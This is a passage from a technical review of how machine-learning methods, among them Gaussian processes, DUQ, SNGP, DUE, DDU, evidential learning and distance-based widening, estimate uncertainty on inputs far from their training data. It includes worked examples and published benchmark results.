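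Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, make the correction depend on an input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the training inputs, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the features. They choose calibration points at all distances, with enough near the edge of the training data, and fit polynomial upper and lower bounds to the error as a function of distance. The method uses the midpoint between the bounds for inputs up to the distance of the farthest training example, and the upper bound for inputs beyond it. It then widens the prediction into a probability box, a pair of curves meant to enclose the true cumulative distribution.

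This assumes that error keeps growing past the edge as the polynomial predicts. A river that suddenly rises faster once the ground is saturated would break that assumption. The distance also does not account for gaps inside the data. If the training inputs form two far-apart clusters, a point midway between them has a distance of about zero and gets the smaller correction.

On eight standard datasets, the boxes contained every test outcome, both inside and outside the training region. The table gives the boxes' average width as a multiple of the range containing the middle 90% of outcomes.

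| Dataset | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Boston | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Power plant | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Naval propulsion | 234.6 | 241.6 |

Boxes this wide easily achieve full coverage. The mixture of predictions that Chen and Ferson used for comparison already covered 89% to 100% of outcomes outside the training region. On the concrete data, the boxes were about five times as wide outside the training region as inside it, so their width could serve as a warning. On the naval data, they were only 3% wider outside, and too wide to be useful in either region.

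## Methods that raise uncertainty with distance from the training data

A Gaussian process doesn't need a separate correction for distance, because its variance already depends on it. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs should be related. After training, the variance of the predicted function at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x.

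Here k_x contains the kernel values between x and each training input, K contains those between the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance, which is the uncertainty before training. The second is how much the data reduce that variance.

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between its two inputs. A common choice is s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. As x moves away from the data, every value in k_x approaches zero, so v(x) rises toward its maximum, s². With a single noise-free training point and s = 50 cm, the standard deviation is 24 cm at half a length scale from the point, 40 cm at one length scale, and about 50 cm at two or more.

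Fitting familiar data usually determines s, and therefore the ceiling. If the noise is the same everywhere, no familiar input can have a higher variance than a very distant one, so the ranking is at least right. But if the noise varies, the noisiest familiar days could put the river alarm's threshold at 60 cm, and a storm with a predicted standard deviation of 50 cm would not trigger it. The same problem arises when a network reverts to the optimal constant solution.

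The predicted value also reverts to the prior mean unless the kernel or the mean function carries a trend. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) combines a decision tree, whose predictions can't leave the range of the training outcomes, with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's prediction gradually replaces the tree's once the input's Mahalanobis distance from the relevant training examples passes a threshold. In a one-dimensional example, the model's predictions continue the upward trend beyond the data, and its intervals widen.

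### Feature collapse

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images are alike, so for images the kernel usually compares features from a deep network. This works only if the network gives unfamiliar images different features from familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the features of familiar ones, so the Gaussian process treats it as familiar. The overlap that Pearce and colleagues describe is the same problem in an ordinary classifier.

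Training the network together with the Gaussian process encourages collapse. The loss includes a complexity penalty, log |K + σ²I|, which falls as the features of training inputs move closer together. For two inputs with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 if their features are unrelated and −1.56 if they are identical. The penalty applies only to training inputs, but a network that moves their features closer together can do the same to other inputs. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes ended up among the points of one class.

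The usual remedy is to make the network φ approximately preserve distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound prevents collapse and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. One way to enforce both is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. A residual block outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the change in x, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

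This argument requires c to be below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues allowed each layer to stretch its input by up to a factor of 3, the lowest limit that did not significantly reduce accuracy. At that value, collapse is possible in principle. They also note that layers that reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distances. The constraint therefore makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

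The experiments suggest that constraining the network helps. Two versions of deep kernel learning separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of about 96% when the network was constrained. Without the constraint, one fell to 88% and the other to 50%, which is chance. But the unconstrained versions also used an older architecture without residual connections, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

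### Distance to class centres

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax with distances. It learns a centre for each class in feature space and scores the class by exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance from the input's features to that centre and ℓ is a length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and the lower that score, the higher the uncertainty. At distances of ℓ, 2ℓ and 3ℓ from the nearest centre, the highest score is 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all approach zero. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty software, notes that the score does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

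To prevent collapse, DUQ penalises features that respond too little or too much to changes in the input. This slows training. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced DUQ, reports 103 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five. When making predictions, DUQ is only 25% slower than an ordinary network. The paper leaves calibrated uncertainty to future work, so a score of 0.61 does not imply a 61% chance of being right.

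DUQ has also been hard to train on larger tasks. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), researchers testing a competing method could not get a reasonable DUQ model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet until they replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation and tuned the settings carefully. Even then, results varied widely between runs. On house numbers, DUQ's detection score was 88.7 ± 6.3, against 89.6 ± 1.6 for deep deterministic uncertainty and 82.9 ± 0.9 for ensembles.

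### A Gaussian process on constrained features

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) puts a Gaussian process on top of a residual network with spectral normalisation. An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine features and fits a Bayesian linear model to them.

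This approximation removes part of the distance dependence. In a linear model with one feature h, one weight, and prior and noise variances of 1, the variance at x is

h(x)² / (1 + Σ h(x_i)²).

If the squared feature averages 1, this is about 0.001 after 1,000 examples and 0.000001 after a million, even at an input far from all of them. More features slow the decline but don't prevent it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed the effect on a curve with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high after 1,000 examples. After a million examples, still with none in the gap, it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty on familiar inputs.

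The paper's own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), keeps the original kernel and summarises the data with a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar at both sizes. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. The table compares how well the methods separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

| Method | Relative running time | Accuracy | AUROC |
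|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 96.6% | 96.7% |

DUQ and SNGP were only 0.8 percentage points better than the ordinary network, whose standard error was 0.8. The comparison also covers only one pair of datasets, though van Amersfoort and colleagues call that pair notably difficult. Neither accuracy nor AUROC measures calibration.

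In a second test, closer to an actual decision, van Amersfoort and colleagues predicted how much individual infants would benefit from a treatment and referred the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert. Compared with referring 10% at random, this reduced DUE's error on the remaining cases from 0.91 to 0.48, and an ensemble's from 1.14 to 0.76. When they added a shift in the data and referred half the cases, the reductions were 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble. Because these reductions were similar, DUE's lead under the shift came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

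### Feature density

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax classifier and adds a density model after training:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation in the usual way.
2. Compute the features of all training examples and fit one normal distribution to each class.
3. For a new input, use the negative log density of its features as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax as aleatoric uncertainty.

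Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that this simple procedure detects unfamiliar images better than DUQ and SNGP, and that it matches deep ensembles on several benchmarks, including distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers and ImageNet images from ImageNet-O. If so, most of the benefit of the earlier methods came from their constrained features, not from their more complex outputs.

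The negative log density keeps growing as the features move away from the training data. Apart from a constant, it is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class, so it is 2 at a distance of 2 and 50 at a distance of 10. But the features may stop changing as the input moves further away. The score is also not in units of error, so it can't show whether a river forecast is wrong by 20 cm or by two metres, or whether an unfamiliar image is easy to classify. Computing the density doesn't change the softmax confidence, so a system has to use the density as a separate alarm.

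Gillis and Trappenberg cite a warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on architecture and training choices. In a fluid-flow test by Ebert and colleagues, a Gaussian process detected the distant wake best, which offers limited independent support for distance-based methods.

### Adding infinitely many features

In two-class Bayesian ReLU networks, confidence approaches a constant far from the data because the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow linearly with distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process with a non-stationary kernel, which makes the standard deviation grow faster than linearly.

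The kernel corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units, one for each position c along an input axis. A unit at c outputs zero until the input passes c, and x − c after that. If the units have independent random weights, their combined variance at x is

τ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3,

where τ² sets its size. Moving further out makes each active unit's output larger and also activates more units, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance. A mirrored set covers negative inputs. The variance is almost zero near the origin, where the user has placed the data by centring and scaling them. The extra process can therefore be added to a trained Bayesian network with little effect on familiar inputs and none on the mean of its logits.

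The table continues the earlier example, in which the logit's mean and standard deviation both equal δ, and adds a variance of 0.01δ³.

| δ | Confidence without the extension | Confidence with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1/C for any number of classes C, using a linear approximation of the network and a version of the probit approximation. When they multiplied test images by growing factors, confidence reached 1/C at fairly small factors. But confidence can approach this limit slowly, as in the table, where it first rises.

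For images with ordinary pixel values, they therefore added the same kind of variance to the network's hidden features. The table shows the resulting detection errors, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. Each figure is the detector's error rate on one group (familiar or unfamiliar) when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the other group correctly. The two versions of the extension differ in how they choose τ².

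| Trained on | Bayesian last layer | Extension, familiar data only | Extension, with noise images | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| SVHN | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 74.7% |

The improvement was large for handwritten digits but negligible for CIFAR-10 when only familiar data was used. The theorem is about classification. For a numerical prediction at distance d from the training data, the standard deviation would grow as d^1.5, while a ReLU network's error on x² grows as d². If the standard deviation is 2d^1.5 and the error is d², the error is one standard deviation at d = 4 and five at d = 100.

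### Training on artificial outside inputs

A network's uncertainty outside the support is arbitrary because no training example constrains it, so several methods supply such examples. Outlier exposure adds a set of unfamiliar inputs x̃ to a classifier's training and penalises any prediction for them that differs from equal probabilities:

loss = log loss on the training data + λ × average of −(1/C) Σ_c ln p(c | x̃).

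Kristiadi and colleagues used the same penalty, with λ = 0.5, to tune their extension on noise images. This improved detection but slightly increased ECE on familiar images. When they replaced the noise with small ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the training data, detection improved further and ECE got worse. A single setting for each layer can't give high variance to the outliers and low variance to familiar images close to them.

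For numerical predictions, noise contrastive priors train a network to predict a wide distribution of outcomes at inputs outside the data. Segonne and colleagues found that this improved the uncertainty but damaged the mean prediction, because the two depend on each other. They instead train the mean first and then adjust only the variance. To generate inputs outside the data, they fit a density model to the training inputs and move points drawn from the data step by step towards lower density. They then train the variance network on the real data, with a penalty that pulls its variance at the generated points towards a chosen prior.

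In a synthetic example, Segonne and colleagues found that generated points produced the intended uncertainty farther from the data only when they were placed near its edge. They find this reassuring because nobody can fill a high-dimensional space with examples. But the method relies on a good density model to locate the edge, and they acknowledge that a poor one could put the points in useless places.

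The choice of prior matters just as much, because it sets the predicted uncertainty outside the training data. Segonne and colleagues match the prior to the uncertainty observed in the training data, and in their synthetic example they used the maximum. An input far outside the data would then get the same uncertainty as the noisiest training input, which is high enough to trigger many alarms but unrelated to the actual error. If an engineer instead matched the river network's prior to an average day, the network would by design give every record storm an ordinary standard deviation.

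### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning aims to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network in a single forward pass. A classifier outputs evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class, and the values e_k + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Evidence works like a count of past outcomes. With two classes, evidence of 50 and 50 indicates a well-supported probability of 0.5, while 0 and 0 indicates ignorance. An ordinary softmax gives 0.5 in both cases, so the distinction would be useful if the evidence were right.

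The difficulty is that training examples have labels for the class but not for the amount of evidence. Consider a loss that averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution and adds λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Dirichlet with no evidence. If class k has true probability q_k at some input, the expected loss there is lowest at

e_k = q_k / λ.

The total evidence is 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 it is 100, whether the training data contain a thousand similar examples or a billion. Counting n real outcomes would instead give evidence of about nq_k for class k. With two equally likely classes, the network's standard deviation on the class probability would stay at 5 percentage points at this λ, although it should approach zero as the number of examples grows. Without the penalty, the evidence would grow without limit even when there are few examples.

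Other evidential losses have different minima, but any loss that simply averages over examples has the same weakness, because its minimum at a given input does not depend on how many similar examples the training data contains. Outside the training data, the network extrapolates the evidence, just as it would a predicted variance.

The evidential score may still rank inputs usefully, as it did in Ebert and colleagues' fluid-flow test, although the ensemble did much better there. In some of Grefsrud and colleagues' experiments, the score showed almost no uncertainty far from the training data. The criticism that evidential learning doesn't count training examples also applies to ensembles. It applies most strongly when someone treats the evidence as a measurement rather than a score that needs testing.

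### Widening by an explicit distance factor

A more direct approach is to measure the distance and multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends on it. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested this in a supplementary experiment for their system for choosing materials experiments. The underlying model was a mixture of three Gaussian processes, not a neural network. A smooth factor between 1 and 4 multiplied its standard deviation, based on three distances:

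- the average distance to the nearest training examples;
- the Mahalanobis distance;
- the distance to the convex hull of the data, after reducing the number of dimensions.

They compared each distance with its 95th percentile on familiar data, and rescaled all the standard deviations by one constant fitted to the errors on held-out familiar data. The table shows the results on inputs beyond the training range. Each ratio is the average standard deviation on these inputs divided by the average on held-out familiar inputs.

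| Test | Ratio before | Ratio after | Coverage of 90% intervals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst activity, higher cobalt levels | 1.73 | 2.90 | 100% | −7.74 |
| Formate oxidation, top 30% of the main input direction | 1.13 | 1.17 | 97.8% | 0.52 |
| Formate oxidation, top 20% | 1.14 | 1.23 | 96.7% | 0.54 |

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and always predicting the average outcome gives an R² of 0. On catalyst activity, the squared error was nearly nine times what predicting the average would give, yet the intervals contained all 56 outcomes. This is useful for a warning system, because the uncertainty rose where the predictions were bad. But the intervals were too wide for their stated level in all three tests, and Feng and colleagues caution that a large ratio alone is not evidence of good calibration.

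The cap also makes the uncertainty level off again, at a higher value. For the storm with a standard deviation of 24 cm and an error of 216 cm, the maximum factor of 4 raises the standard deviation to 96 cm. That would trigger an alarm set at 60 cm, although the error would still be 2.25 standard deviations. For a storm twice as far from the data, the factor would still be at most 4.

The main SPARC results don't use this factor. In a laboratory campaign, 8 of the 11 catalysts the system recommended met the target of needing less than 300 mV of excess voltage, compared with 18 of the 125 initial catalysts. However, the selection rule limits the bonus for uncertainty to 1.96 mV, while the measured values ranged from 242 to 308 mV. Uncertainty can have had little influence on the choices, so this success is weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

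An unrelated method with the same name forecasts human movement. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, multiply the predicted variance by

κ = 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ,

where φ is the feature vector and Λ is a small constant matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the training data. The factor has no cap and is large for feature vectors that point in directions rare in training. The 10% of forecasts with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error. Hossain and colleagues caution that κ depends on the learned features and is not a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs. If an unfamiliar movement produced short features, as Kang and colleagues observed for many altered images, κ would fall towards 1 and the method would widen the forecast less than it does for familiar movements.
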